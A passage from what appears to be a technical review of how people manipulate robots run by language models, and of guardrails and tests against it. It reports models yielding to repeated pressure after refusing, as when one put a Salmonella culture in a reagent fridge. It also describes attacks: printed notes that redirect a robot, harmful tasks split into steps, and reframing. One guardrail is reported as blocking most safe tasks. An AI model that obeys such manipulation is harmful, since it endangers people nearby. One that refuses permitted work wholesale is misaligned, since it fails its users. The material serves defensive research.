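Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, demonstrated the problem using a small humanoid robot facing the edge of a table. When a person told it to walk forward, it refused because there was no support ahead. The person repeated the command, and the robot objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot accepted this and walked forward when it next heard the command.

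The robot's program accepts a command only if five conditions hold. The robot must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, and be free to do it now. The person's role must oblige the robot to obey, and the action must not violate a principle. The promise affected only the last condition, through a rule that amounts to

$$\text{no support ahead} \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{exception} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{walking forward may cause harm}$$

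The robot's sonar detected no support, but the program treated the promise as an exception to the rule that walking without support is dangerous. Because the program could no longer infer that walking was dangerous, the person's authority was enough to make the robot obey. Briggs and Scheutz describe no step in which the robot checks the promise. They present the demonstration as a proof of concept and call for more systematic tests.

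"Walk forward" is a request, while "I will catch you" is evidence about what will happen if the robot complies. People often combine the two, as in "Go ahead and pour, the water's cool". A robot that treats the whole sentence as a request misses a claim it could check, but accepting all of it as fact lets the speaker switch off the safety rule.

### When a promise should change the action

Let $g$ be the benefit of taking the step, $L$ the loss if the robot falls, and $p$ the probability that the person catches it. On average, the step is worthwhile if

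$$p\,g > (1-p)\,L, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{L}{L+g}$$

If a fall is 20 times as bad as a successful step is good, the robot should be more than 95% sure that the person will catch it.

How much the promise raises $p$ depends on who else would make it. Suppose half of the people standing at the table would catch the robot, and 90% of those people would say so. If only 3% of the others would make the same promise by mistake, then

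$$p = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.03} \approx 0.97$$

and the robot should take the step. But if 30% of the others would promise to catch it and then let it fall for fun, $p$ is only 0.75 and the robot should stay where it is. A robot that always acts on promises gives such people a reason to make them, so its policy can make the promises it hears less reliable.

A robot should rely even less on a promise when a person could get hurt. Suppose someone promises to move their hand before the robot pours, and a scald is 10,000 times as bad as a filled mug is good. Before pouring, the robot would need to be 99.99% sure that the hand will be out of the way. If the robot starts from even odds, the promise could make it that sure only if fewer than about one in 11,000 people who would leave their hand in place would make the same promise. A behavioural invariant is stricter,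 because it does not allow the robot to trade a small chance of a scald for a filled mug.

The robot can still use the promise to decide what to check. At the table, it could look for a pair of hands in front of the edge and wait until they are close enough to catch it. It still has to trust the person once its weight has passed the edge, because no sensor can confirm what the person will do next. The robot's owner can reasonably accept that risk to the robot, but can't accept the risk of a scald on a visitor's behalf.

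If the promise is false, the robot reasons the same way and falls. Whether it has broken its rule depends on how the developer wrote the exception. If the exception applies whenever someone *promises* to catch the robot, the robot can keep the rule and still smash on the floor. An exception that applies only if someone *will* catch it is closer to what the developer wants, but the robot cannot check this in advance. Requiring hands within 10 cm of the robot's path is a compromise, since the robot can measure this and it makes a fall much less likely.

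Standing still is safe here whether or not the promise is true, unlike with the slipping kettle. If the robot refuses, the only loss is that the task doesn't get done, which is a good reason to require evidence beyond the promise itself.

The robot can also treat warnings differently from reassurances. A sensible default is to act on a warning at once and check it afterwards, but to check a reassurance before acting on it. If someone says there is a child behind the robot, stopping may prevent an injury, and a false warning delays the robot by only a few seconds. If someone says the water is cool, checking takes only a few seconds, while acting on a false claim could scald somebody.

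Explaining a refusal helps people fix the problem, but it can also help them deceive the robot. When the robot said that there was no support ahead, it revealed what a dishonest person would need to lie about. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that the phrasing of a refusal matters. A robot that checks the relevant facts itself can explain its refusals more freely, because knowing the reason does not help a liar much.

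### What 21 students tried on a Misty robot

Abbo, Desideri and colleagues (2025), in *Can you be my mum?*, studied what ordinary people say when they try to get round a robot's rules. They recruited 21 university students with no experience of manipulating language models. The students believed that a language model was running Misty, a small social robot, but a researcher was operating the robot from a script.

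Each student played three scenes and made three attempts in each, which gave 189 sentences. In one scene, the student tried to make the robot declare its love; in another, to make a robot coach force them to train; and in the last, to make the robot tell them they had sung badly. One researcher sorted the sentences by hand into five kinds of appeal. A sentence could contain several kinds, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

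| Kind of appeal | Sentences | Share of 189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons, explanations or added context | 128 | 68% |
| False claims about reality, contradictions or insults | 53 | 28% |
| Emotion, including three threats | 39 | 21% |
| Role-play or fiction | 34 | 18% |
| Bargaining | 16 | 8% |

About a third of the sentences used only reasons. This makes manipulation hard to detect from the form of a sentence, because honest people also give reasons when they want a robot to change its plan. A filter that checked only for role-play and insults would miss most of what these students tried.

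The students used different appeals against different rules. Abbo and colleagues report the appeals by scene, and their percentages imply that 31 of the 34 uses of role-play came from the scene about love. The singing scene accounted for 40 of the 53 uses of false claims, contradictions or insults. People might use other appeals against a rule about knives. Someone in a hurry, for example, might rely even more on giving reasons, but the study did not test this because all its rules were social.

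The study also cannot show which appeals work, because the robot was scripted to refuse the first two attempts in each scene and to choose at random whether to give in on the third. The sample was small, and Abbo and colleagues had asked the students to break the rules, so the shares do not estimate how often people would do this at home. The sentences are most useful as a starting point for tests on real models, which Abbo and colleagues recommend.

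### Identity and described harms in older models

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested real language models, but without a physical robot, in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*. A journal published the study in 2025, according to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), but the models are considerably older. One experiment used GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, and the other used four chatbots from December 2023.

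In the experiment on identity, the researchers gave the models a sentence about a robot's task and inserted a description of a person. They then measured the probability each model gave to each possible ending, such as low, medium or high trust. For a manufacturing task, GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to people described as blind or paralysed. Mistral 7B gave a probability of at least 0.7 to a "high" security risk when the person was described as Palestinian, Muslim or Middle-Eastern.

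GPT-3.5 predicted a dirty room when the prompt used a name for Romani people that many of them consider a slur, but not when the prompt used "Romani". This is an especially clear failure of relational invariance because both words refer to the same people and the difference came entirely from the wording.

A robot may learn about a person from somebody else. If its trust depends on that description, whoever supplies it can influence how the robot treats the person. For example, a resident could get a robot to keep its distance from a visitor by mentioning the visitor's religion. But a complete ban on using personal information would go too far, since a kitchen robot should take more care with a kettle when a small child is nearby.

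The experiment on harmful tasks asked the chatbots whether 31 tasks were acceptable for a robot and, separately, how feasible they were.

| Chatbot in December 2023 | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 |

All four models accepted a task that involved taking mobility aids away from their users. They were much better at rejecting a harmful task when the prompt named the harm than when it only described the actions. For instance, all four rejected a task labelled as sexual predation, but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted one that described covert photography in a shower room.

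Azeem and colleagues consider a model unsafe if it fails on even one task. This is the right standard for refuting an invariant, but they ran each prompt only once in each condition, so the counts are not reliable failure rates. Their use of the feasibility ratings is more questionable, because they count it as a failure when a model rates a harmful task as feasible. Theft may well be feasible for a robot, and a model could rate it as feasible and still refuse to steal. The acceptability ratings are better evidence of what a model would approve.

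Context can change the right answer. A request to hand over a photograph in exchange for money might be blackmail in an office but an ordinary sale in a gallery. Asking the models to judge whether a task was acceptable, as well as how difficult it was, reduced the share of wrong decisions across harmful and harmless tasks from about a fifth to about an eighth.

### Splitting a task into steps

Someone can also split a harmful task into steps, which is related to describing the harm without naming it but not the same. Suppose someone asks the kitchen robot to put a knife in a box, close the lid, and take the box to the playroom. Each request is harmless in many homes, but together they give a child a knife. A check applied to each request separately could approve all three. Catching the problem requires keeping track of what is in the box. Azeem and colleagues did not test requests divided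 in this way.

Newer studies suggest that current models may be vulnerable to it. In Sun and colleagues' tests on a physical robot, only 12 of 214 safety refusals came after the robot had started the task. In 11 of those 12, the sign of danger was already visible in the first image. Sun and colleagues infer that the models check for harm once at the start and rarely check again. If so, they could easily miss a danger that appears only at a later step.

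Alt found that models acted unsafely in 21% of episodes when they gave a single answer and in 43% when they issued one command at a time and received feedback. No one in these episodes divided a harmful task to disguise it, so the results do not measure how well that tactic works. But a manipulator who used it would be working in the step-by-step setting, where the models already performed worse.

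Neither study varied the identity of the people involved, so these newer results do not show whether the findings on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B still hold.

### Insisting without giving a reason

Alt also tested how models respond when a person insists. If a model declined a dangerous task, a scripted operator pushed back up to three times, first with a reassurance, then with an appeal to authority, then with a complaint about the consequences of refusing. The script's wording varied by task but was the same in chat and in robot control, and it added no information about the hazard.

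Models gave in to social manipulation about twice as often when they controlled a robot as when they answered in chat. In one example, an operator wanted a model to store a Salmonella culture in a fridge reserved for reagents. Alt shows one episode from each of six settings. In four of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first declined and then put the culture in the fridge.

If a model's first refusal was right, nothing it heard afterwards should have changed its decision. A supervisor's claim of authority may be relevant to who gets to decide, and an operator who says the fridge is safe might know the laboratory, but the records in front of the model identified the culture, and the operator gave no reason to doubt them.

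Some models held out fairly well. In all six settings, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol acted unsafely in at most 10% of episodes, counting those in which they gave way to pressure, though even a rate below 10% is too high for an invariant. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate rose from 2% in chat to 80% in the simulator.

Sun and colleagues found that robots often comply without being pressured. GPT-6 Sol refused 76% of the requests in text and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 100%, but neither model refused any in their 201 trials on the physical robot.

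The reasons for refusing also matter. Of the 69 times that models refused to stab the baby doll before moving, 35 were based on the possibility that it was a real infant and 22 on what the act would represent. Refusing in case the infant is real is sensible, but someone could try to overcome that refusal by falsely assuring the model that it is a doll. Sun and colleagues did not test this. A refusal based on what the act represents would probably be harder to overcome this way, because calling the object a doll does not answer the objection.

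In a December 2025 video, a humanoid fires a pellet gun at a presenter after he reframes a request it had refused. The anecdote is disputed because the video does not show what was controlling the robot.

### One false claim in a fleet of robots

A false warning can also cause trouble, particularly when many robots share a plan. In *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems*, Khalid and Min (2026) simulated a warehouse in which 3 to 12 robots collected and delivered goods. A language model supervised the fleet. During each run, it received a false obstacle report that appeared to come from a safety authority.

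Khalid and Min assumed that the model believed the report, so their results concern the damage that follows, not how often such lies succeed. The damage spreads through rerouting, since the robots do not pass the claim to each other. The planner reserves a path for each robot in turn, so one robot's detour may occupy space that another needed. A robot whose route was never near the supposed obstacle may then have to change course too.

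The method treats the report as unconfirmed and never adds it to the trusted map. A separate language model, which does not see the original message, sends some robots to inspect the reported obstacles, puts others on temporary detours, and leaves the rest on their existing routes. When a robot sees that a reported obstacle is not there, the planner reopens the space and shortens the detours.

To measure the result, Khalid and Min compare each method with a fleet that simply believes the report. If $D$ is the extra distance the robots travel because of the claim, then

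$$\text{containment} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{method}}}{D_{\text{believe}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the claim caused no extra travel, and 0 means that the method did no better than believing it. A negative score means that checking the claim caused more travel than believing it would have.

| False obstacles | 3 robots | 6 robots | 9 robots | 12 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cells on some routes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
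| Longer barriers on every route | −0.65 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| A mixture, some of it irrelevant to the routes | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The score is negative because the barriers crossed all three robots' routes. One robot had to inspect them while the other two waited or took detours, so the team's extra travel was 65% greater than if it had believed the lie. Small teams have few robots to spare for checking.

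The three simpler checking methods all scored below zero in every condition in the table. One of them, which sent every robot to inspect, scored −22.1 with three robots and mixed obstacles. Checking every claim as thoroughly as possible can therefore hurt performance far more than the lie itself.

In further runs, the report was that obstacles had sealed off some delivery points. A fleet that accepted the report could not finish. The new method did finish, but with six or nine robots it took longer than a simpler method that inspected those points immediately. The new method was slower because it sent a robot to check only once the remaining deliveries appeared impossible.

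These are good results for the larger fleets, but the distances exclude inspections after the last delivery, which makes the method look better. A more serious limitation is that every obstacle report was false. In a real warehouse, some warnings are true, and a robot that keeps to its route might drive towards a fallen shelf. The method does compare how soon a robot would reach the reported obstacle with how soon an inspector could get there. Khalid and Min leave partly true reports to future work.

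The default of acting on warnings at once therefore needs a limit. In the kitchen, a person who repeatedly claims that a child is behind the robot could keep it from ever finishing the tea. The robot should stop and look the first time. After that, it can rely on its own view of the empty floor as long as that view stays clear.

### Exploiting a rule that the robot keeps

People can also take advantage of a robot that never breaks its rules, and the more reliably a robot keeps a rule, the more confidently they can exploit it. This problem is related to social manipulation but falls outside its definition.

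Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, uses game theory to study the problem at pedestrian crossings. The situation resembles the game of chicken, in which each side would like the other to give way but both want to avoid a collision. Suppose crossing at once is worth 1 to a pedestrian, being hit costs 100,000, and the vehicle fails to give way with probability $q$. Stepping out is worthwhile if

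$$(1-q) \times 1 > q \times 100{,}000, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < \frac{1}{100{,}001}$$

These numbers are illustrative. A human driver may be distracted or aggressive, so a careful pedestrian waits. If a vehicle always gives way, $q$ is zero and the pedestrian can step out every time. Millard-Ball concludes that pedestrians could act with impunity around cautious autonomous vehicles. He points out that this could make cities better for walking, but would also slow the vehicles down and might discourage people from using them.

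The model describes a vehicle that can stop, but a vehicle moving at speed cannot stop for someone who steps out a metre in front of it, so pedestrians would still have some reason to be careful. Fines and cameras could also deter people from deliberately blocking vehicles.

According to news reports, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis in 2023 by placing objects on them. In 2024, a passenger in the same city filmed two men standing in front of her Waymo taxi and asking for her phone number while the car stayed still. The car followed its rule against driving at people, which protected the men but left the passenger stuck.

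Adding a small amount of unpredictability to deter manipulation would break the invariant and put people at risk. In the example, a vehicle that failed to give way once in 100,000 encounters would deter a calculating pedestrian, but a fleet with a million such encounters a day would fail to give way ten times a day. The people most likely to get hurt would be children and distracted adults, who had not made the calculation.

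The kitchen robot's distance rule has a similar weakness. If the safety filter makes the robot retreat from anyone who comes too close, a person can steer it by walking towards it. At 0.5 m/s, they could force it back across a four-metre kitchen in about eight seconds, perhaps towards the stairs or another person. Under the weaker rule, which only forbids moving towards someone nearby, people could block the robot but not steer it.

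For most household tasks, getting stuck is a tolerable failure. But a robot carrying urgent medicine needs another way to get it delivered, such as calling staff after being unable to move for 30 seconds. The robot can then keep following its distance rule, and the person who blocks the corridor gains much less.

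## Safety checks that do not depend on what the robot is told

People can exploit a robot's distance rule, but they can't persuade the robot to break it, because the safety filter that enforces the rule uses only the proposed movement and the measured positions. Developers would like the same protection against hazards that are harder to measure than distance, such as bleach in a coffee cup.

### Noninterference and the hot plate

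Noninterference, the security property mentioned earlier, gives a precise definition of this kind of protection. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, describe a computer as a machine that receives a sequence $w$ of commands from different users. Let $\mathrm{out}_u(w)$ be what user $u$ sees after the sequence, and let $w_{-G}$ be the same sequence with every command from a group $G$ deleted. The group does not interfere with $u$ if

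$$\mathrm{out}_u(w) = \mathrm{out}_u(w_{-G}) \quad \text{for every } w$$

So $u$ sees exactly what they would have seen if the group had never typed anything. The same definition works for a set of commands. If the commands that create, change and delete a file do not interfere with a user, nobody can use them to alter what that user reads in the file. This example is about preventing tampering, which is closer to what a robot needs than keeping secrets, the best-known use of noninterference.

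For a robot, let $s$ be the state of the robot and the room as its trusted sensors report it, and let $m$ be everything that untrusted people have said or shown to it. The safety check permits a set of movements $A(s, m)$. Two runs that differ only in $m$ must permit the same movements whenever they reach the same state:

$$A(s, m) = A(s, \varnothing) \quad \text{for all } s, m$$

Here $\varnothing$ means that nobody has said anything. A guest can still ask for tea, because the request may affect which permitted movement the robot chooses. Engineers can sometimes establish this property from the design, without comparing runs. If the check has no input for $m$, $m$ can't change its result for a given movement in a given state.

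But strict noninterference rules out some good behaviour. Suppose the robot is about to hand someone a plate, and a stranger says the plate is hot. If the check would have permitted the handover without the warning, it must still permit it. The developer could avoid this only by having the robot treat every plate as hot.

A weaker rule lets untrusted input tighten a limit but never loosen it:

$$A(s, m) \subseteq A(s, \varnothing)$$

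To build this, the developer first computes the permitted movements without using $m$, then removes any that a warning rules out. The component that interprets warnings doesn't need to detect false messages, because it can only remove movements from the list. If someone says "the plate is hot", the robot puts the plate on the counter instead of handing it over. If someone says "the plate is cool", the permitted movements stay the same, so a robot whose thermometer reads 70°C still may not hand the plate over.

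One of the formula's two gaps is that someone joking could cancel a true warning by saying "no, it isn't". The robot would return to its default limits and still satisfy the formula. To prevent this, the developer can require that new messages only shrink the permitted set, so that only a trusted reading can lift a restriction.

A warning can also rule out the only safe movement. If someone tells the robot that the floor behind it is wet, and it will not reverse as a result, it can no longer back away from a person walking towards it. In every state, the developer therefore has to keep a fallback action that no message can rule out. Often the fallback is to stop, but here it is to retreat slowly.

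### The cost of believing every warning

The main objection to the one-way rule is that anyone can stop the robot's work by repeating false warnings. As with the false claim that a child is behind the robot, the developer can limit the delay by having the robot check once and then disregard repeats. If a check takes 15 seconds and the robot disregards the same warning for five minutes after finding nothing, a persistent liar can take up only about 5% of its time. However, the robot would also disregard the warning if it became true during those five minutes, so this is reasonable only for dangers that its own sensors would detect. A robot can't check a claim that the soup contains nuts, for example, and would have to ask someone it has reason to trust.

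### Checking the request, the plan or each movement

Developers call a component that can block harmful instructions, plans or actions a guardrail. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, distinguish guardrails by where they intervene:

| Where the check sits | What it can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| On the request | The words, and sometimes a camera image | What the robot will actually do |
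| On the plan | All the intended steps before the robot moves | Changes in the room after the plan is made |
| On each movement | The next action and the current state | Harm that builds up over many steps, unless it keeps a record |

In the earlier example of a knife carried to a playroom in a closed box, checking each request separately misses the danger. A check on the plan detects it if one plan contains all the steps, and a check on each movement detects it only if it keeps a record of what is in the box.

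Where a check is placed also affects how much its verdict depends on what people say. A request check reads the untrusted words, so rephrasing the request can change its verdict. A plan check can ignore the words and evaluate only the proposed steps, so the request still influences the plan but not the standard the check applies.

This works only if the plan uses a fixed set of commands. If the planner can add remarks in ordinary language, it may copy the claim "the water is cool" into the plan and so pass it to the check.

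### What RoboGuard, AgentSpec and PROTEA read

RoboGuard checks the robot's plan against formulas that it derives from general rules for each scene, without reading the user's request. Ravichandran and colleagues tested it on seven kinds of harmful behaviour, each phrased in ten ways and tried in three simulated settings. An automated attack prepared without access to RoboGuard succeeded in 2.3% of attempts. When the attacker could see the internal state of both RoboGuard and the map, the rate rose to 5.2%.

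The difference is small, but it illustrates a limit of noninterference. An attacker who can't change a check can still look for harmful plans that the check permits. RoboGuard also depends on how well its language model reasons. In the office setting, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the model reasoned step by step and 12.8% when it wrote the formulas directly.

On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful behaviours that the automated attack attempted and allowed all ten safe tasks. Even with no failures in 35 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 8%.

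*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing rules, each made up of an event, a condition and a response. It usually checks each action just before the robot carries it out. For instance, when the robot is about to throw an object, a rule can make it stop if the object is fragile.

AgentSpec can respond by stopping the robot, running an action the developer chose beforehand, asking the user, or telling the language model to reconsider. The last two weaken the check's independence, because the user who approves a dangerous pour may be the person who asked for it, and a false claim may already have misled the model.

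In its developers' tests, AgentSpec eliminated all hazardous actions by simulated household robots and added only milliseconds of delay. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote its rules, about 96% of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazardous ones.

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) addresses harm spread over many steps by using a language model to judge each planned step. The judge receives the next step, the objects relevant to the plan and a record of earlier steps, but not the user's request. If the judge accepts a step, a second call to a language model predicts how the step will change the room, and the judge uses that prediction for the next step. If the judge finds a step harmful, the robot halts.

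To test PROTEA, Altaweel and colleagues inserted harmful sequences into some of 750 ordinary household plans, such as pouring detergent into a glass and later emptying it into a coffee maker. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method in which the judge read the whole plan at once. Precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged.

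| Model used as judge | Precision, whole plan | Recall, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 94% | 81% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 86% | 75% | 86% |
| Grok-3-mini | 93% | 96% | 69% | 95% |

For these three models, checking step by step raised more false alarms and caught no more harm. The judges flagged harmless steps that looked suspicious in isolation, such as walking towards a bin, and wasteful ones, such as throwing away clean towels. Step-by-step checking did help three other models. They caught only 51% to 79% of harmful plans when they read the whole plan, and PROTEA raised that share substantially.

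These precision figures would be lower in a real home. Most household plans are harmless, so even a modest false-positive rate would produce more false alarms than true ones.

### Six guardrails on the same tasks

Developers usually test guardrails on tasks they choose themselves, which makes the results hard to compare. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore attached six guardrails in turn to the same simulated household robot. They used 300 safe tasks and 300 unsafe instructions, covering ten kinds of risk such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. Five attack methods disguised the unsafe instructions, three using fixed templates and two using automated search.

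The main planner was GPT-4o, and the researchers repeated the tests with DeepSeek-V3.2. They counted a hazard as realised if the harmful result occurred in the simulator. For tasks with no defined end state, they used a language model to judge the outcome from the robot's actions.

Besides RoboGuard and AgentSpec, they tested Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard, which are models trained to classify inputs as safe or unsafe. In MADRA, several language models debate the request. RoboSafe uses a language model to write checks, which a program runs before every action. These are the averages over the five attacks with GPT-4o, when the guardrails received only text:

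| Guardrail | What it checks | Unsafe requests it missed | Hazards realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.7% |
| AgentSpec | Each movement | 80.5% | 35.6% |
| RoboGuard | Plan | 82.1% | 23.9% |
| Llama Guard | Plan | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| Llama Guard | Request | 40.0% | 20.1% |
| EMBGuard | Request | 33.1% | 19.7% |
| EMBGuard | Plan | 38.0% | 19.6% |
| MADRA | Request | 22.1% | 13.4% |
| RoboSafe | Each movement | 7.2% | 5.8% |

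Every guardrail helped, but none came close to enforcing an invariant. Even with RoboSafe, about one unsafe request in 17 led to harm. If each attempt independently carried that risk, someone who tried 12 times would have about a 50% chance of causing harm at least once.

Checking the plan instead of the request did not lower the average miss rate, but it made the guardrails much less sensitive to how the attacker disguised the request. Llama Guard missed 15% of unsafe requests under one attack and 67% under another when it checked the request, but between 41% and 48% when it checked the plan. EMBGuard's miss rate ranged from 8% to 65% on requests and from 35% to 43% on plans. The same pattern appeared with DeepSeek-V3.2.

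RoboSafe's low hazard rate came at a very high price, as its results on the safe tasks show:

| Guardrail | Safe tasks wrongly blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard on the plan | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard on the plan | 31.1% | 45.8% |
| RoboSafe | 91.0% | 11.3% |

RoboSafe blocked about 90% of safe tasks, so much of its apparent success at preventing harm may come from blocking almost everything. Llama Guard blocked only 2.7% of safe tasks when it checked the request. RoboSafe also checked actions against the simulator's own record of the room, which is more accurate than what a real robot's cameras provide.

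The delays varied just as widely. AgentSpec's rules took almost no time, and the two trained classifiers took less than a second per task. RoboGuard took 7.6 seconds, MADRA 9.7 and RoboSafe 22.8. A safe task took 2.8 times as long with RoboGuard as without a guardrail, and 4.5 times as long with RoboSafe. A delay of several seconds before the robot starts may be acceptable, but a check that has to detect a hand moving towards a kettle needs to finish in a fraction of a second.

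AgentSpec and RoboGuard did much worse here than in their developers' own tests. This is especially surprising for AgentSpec, because its developers also drew their household tasks from SafeAgentBench, the collection used in this benchmark. But they did not use the same disguised requests, and rules written for known hazards may not cover others. RoboGuard's original tests mostly involved driving, searching and avoiding people, and used three general rules suited to those tasks, whereas the benchmark's hazards included appliances and poisons. A guardrail's published success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do with other tasks and rules.

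### How RoboGuard missed most requests and halved the hazards

RoboGuard missed 82% of unsafe requests but cut hazards from 47.7% to 23.9%. This is possible partly because many unsafe requests fail anyway, so letting them through adds no harm. They fail because the planner refuses or the robot can't complete the task.

But that can't explain the whole reduction. Out of 100 unsafe requests, about 48 would cause harm with no guardrail. If RoboGuard intervened in only 18 cases and prevented harm in all of them, about 30 hazards would remain, but the benchmark found 24.

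Wang and colleagues attribute the low hazard rate to replanning. When RoboGuard rejects a plan, the planner has to write another, which may be harmless. This would explain how the miss rate could be high while the hazard rate was low, if the benchmark counted at least some of these episodes as misses because RoboGuard did not end them. The hazard rate is the more useful figure for the people in the kitchen. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it fell from 41.9% to 23.7%, although the recorded miss rate was even higher, at 92.7%.

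### Why camera images made text checks weaker

A guardrail that sees the room should have an advantage, since it could notice the hand over the mug. In the benchmark, however, adding the robot's camera image made both classifiers worse at preventing harm:

| Guardrail | Hazards realised, text only | Hazards realised, text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard on the request | 20.1% | 28.6% |
| Llama Guard on the plan | 21.2% | 34.1% |
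| EMBGuard on the request | 19.7% | 32.4% |
| EMBGuard on the plan | 19.6% | 31.2% |

This also happened with DeepSeek-V3.2. Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture of an ordinary kitchen dilutes the warning signs in the text. This fits their finding that Llama Guard, when checking the plan, also blocked fewer safe tasks with images (11.7%) than without them (21.7%). The image seems to have made the classifier more lenient in general, so a stricter threshold might recover some of the lost protection.

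The finding does not show that guardrails should ignore the robot's surroundings. All the attacks in the benchmark worked through text, so a text check had a good chance of spotting them. It would be much less likely to catch the ordinary-sounding requests that Sun and colleagues used, where only the objects on the table revealed the danger.

### Printed notes and masked text

Images can also contain text. Samarakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested whether a printed note on a table could redirect a robot sorting fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. They ran 5,670 trials on still photographs, including 270 controls with a harmless note. No robot moved, and a successful attack usually meant choosing the wrong basket, so the study measures obedience to notes and not physical harm.

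The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never changed the result. Stating the sorting rule in the operator's command did not protect the models. With Gemini, the notes succeeded in 41.2% of trials when the command included the full rule and 21.3% when it gave only the destination.

In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so its obedience was not accidental. Samarakoon and colleagues think Qwen did better mainly because it attended less to text in the scene, and they warn that a more noticeable note might work on it.

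They tried three defences:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| An instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| A separate call to the same model to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Masking all text in the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The separate call received the same photograph, so the note could mislead the checker as well as the planner. Masking removes the words before the photograph reaches any model. If the mask covers the whole note, the planner receives the same image regardless of the note's wording, which is noninterference by design. Masking stopped all 5,400 attacks, but those trials reused 60 photographs with the note in a standard place, so the result mainly shows that the text detector found every note in those photographs. The detector might miss handwriting or a crumpled label.

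Like strict noninterference, masking can block information the robot needs. It did not impair the sorting task, but Samarakoon and colleagues point out that it could impair tasks that require reading labels on medicines, food or shelves. It would also hide safety information, such as the word "bleach" on a bottle.

One compromise based on the one-way rule is for the planner to work from the masked image while a separate component reads the labels and can only add restrictions. A "bleach" label would stop the robot from pouring the bottle into a cup, but a "safe to drink" note would have no effect. If the robot has to fetch a particular medicine, it could use the label to choose between bottles, as long as the label can't change what the robot may do with them.

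### What separation can't provide

Separate safety checks have an advantage over training the planner to be careful because a planner can't change rules it has no access to, even if someone has completely misled it. Engineers can also test the checks separately from the planner. But this separation protects only the rules, and the checks still rely on sensor data, which can be wrong.

PROTEA has a further weakness because it predicts how the room changes during a plan. If each prediction were right 99% of the time, 30 in a row would all be right only 74% of the time. A robot could correct some of these errors by updating its record from its cameras after every step.

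Many of these checks also rely on a language model. Keeping the user's request away from that model prevents manipulation through the request, but text on objects can still get into the map or the plan. The model may also miss the same hazards as the planner. If neither has learned that mixing two cleaning products produces toxic gas, the check adds delay without making the robot safer. Fixed rules avoid this problem for the hazards they cover, but AgentSpec's results show how many hazards they can miss.

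Some harms can't be judged without knowing what people want. Throwing away a phone is harmful if a stranger asked for it, but not if the owner did. PROTEA does not read the request, and its judges found the loss of important items the hardest category to detect. The developer could let the owner approve such actions through an app that guests can't use. Goguen and Meseguer's definition allows this because it applies to a chosen group of users, which can exclude the owner. The check should block a pour over somebody's hand no matter who approves it.

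## Testing whether an invariant holds

Somebody has to check that the finished robot keeps its rules, whether its developer relies on training, a safety filter or a guardrail. Kolhar (2026), in *We know how to build smarter robots*, argues that listing the situations that matter and trying each one does not work for robots that learn by trial and error, because they can behave in too many ways for anyone to list. Kolhar tests humanoids at Figure AI but writes in a personal capacity.

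Testers have four main alternatives, which support different conclusions:

| Method | What testers do | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Paired (metamorphic) tests | Run the robot twice with one thing changed | That the robot reacts to something irrelevant, or ignores something relevant |
| Falsification | Search for a run that breaks the rule | That the invariant is false, with an example |
| Statistical trials | Run random cases and count violations | An upper limit on the violation rate in the tested conditions |
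| Formal verification | Prove that no run of a mathematical model breaks the rule | That the invariant holds in the model |

### Changing one thing at a time

A program that scores a run by looking only at the final state can miss a lot. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* describes a robot that put all the plastic bottles in a bin, as instructed, but also put in an orange. A simple check would record the run as a success.

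Metamorphic testing reduces this difficulty by comparing two runs. The tester changes one thing between them and states beforehand how the robot's behaviour should differ, if at all. If the change should make no difference, the pair tests relational invariance. LIBERO-MAX used similar pairs of runs for changes in the middle of a task.

A small set of tests for the kitchen robot, with a dummy hand and cold water, might look like this:

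| Change | Expected relation | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| "Grab the mug" replaces "pick up the mug" | Same movement | The robot depends on exact wording |
| The speaker claims to be a chef | Same knife speed and distance from people | A claim can loosen a safety rule |
| A bowl appears at the far end of the counter | Same movement | Clutter distracts the robot |
| The light dims slightly | Same movement | The robot relies on brightness |
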